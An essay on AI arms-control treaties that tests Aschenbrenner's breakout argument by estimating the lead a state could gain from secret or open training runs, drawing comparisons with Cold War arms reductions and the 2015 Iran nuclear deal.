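In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues against an early treaty on the grounds that breakout would be too easy. He contrasts limits on AI with the nuclear reductions of the 1980s, which left each superpower with so many thousands of weapons that neither could have gained much by secretly building more. If both had given up every weapon, a secret programme could have given one of them an overwhelming advantage. He thinks a secret AI programme could do the same.

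His claim can be tested by estimating how much of a lead a cheat would gain:

lead gained = time before detection + time rivals need to catch up after detecting it

Suppose a state secretly starts a training run on 100,000 chips that will take just under five months. If inspectors discover it after two months and rivals need another month to resume their own work, the state gains a lead of about three months. The treaty has worked if a decisive advantage takes a lead of one to three years, as Aschenbrenner expects in most cases, but it has failed if AI is improving itself so fast that a few months are enough.

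A cheat would gain less from a smaller secret site. A 10,000-chip site that stayed hidden for a whole year would finish only about a quarter of the four-year run. The danger would be much greater if better methods had shortened the run and inspectors had not lowered the limit.

A state could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using every chip it had declared. Rivals would know immediately, but a million chips could finish the run in about two weeks. Rivals would have to respond before then or start runs of their own. A treaty that let states keep a million chips ready to use would therefore be risky even under perfect monitoring.

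Aschenbrenner's own comparison suggests a partial answer, which is for both sides to keep similar numbers of monitored chips. A state that broke the agreement would then gain only the few days or weeks its rival needed to follow. The balance would be more like the Cold War, when both sides had thousands of weapons, than like a world in which neither had any. But the two states would be racing again within weeks, with all the dangers the treaty was meant to prevent. Destroying chips or keeping them switched off would give diplomats more time, though it would also mean losing the civilian work those chips could do.

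The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on a similar calculation. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plants every day, so governments expected to have most of that year to respond.

Training a model is also only part of a military breakout. Rivals would have longer to react if the state still had to build new weapons, so Aschenbrenner's warning is most convincing for cyberattacks. An army could change its drone software within hours to remove the need for human approval, long before inspectors noticed. But a rival with similar drones could do the same almost as quickly, so the cheating side's advantage would come mainly from surprise.

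Early detection helps only if governments are willing to act on it. A suspicious rhythm on a power meter might come from a harmless machine, and the accused state might refuse an inspection to protect other secrets. Leaders would then have to decide whether to wait for better evidence while a run that might take only two weeks continued.
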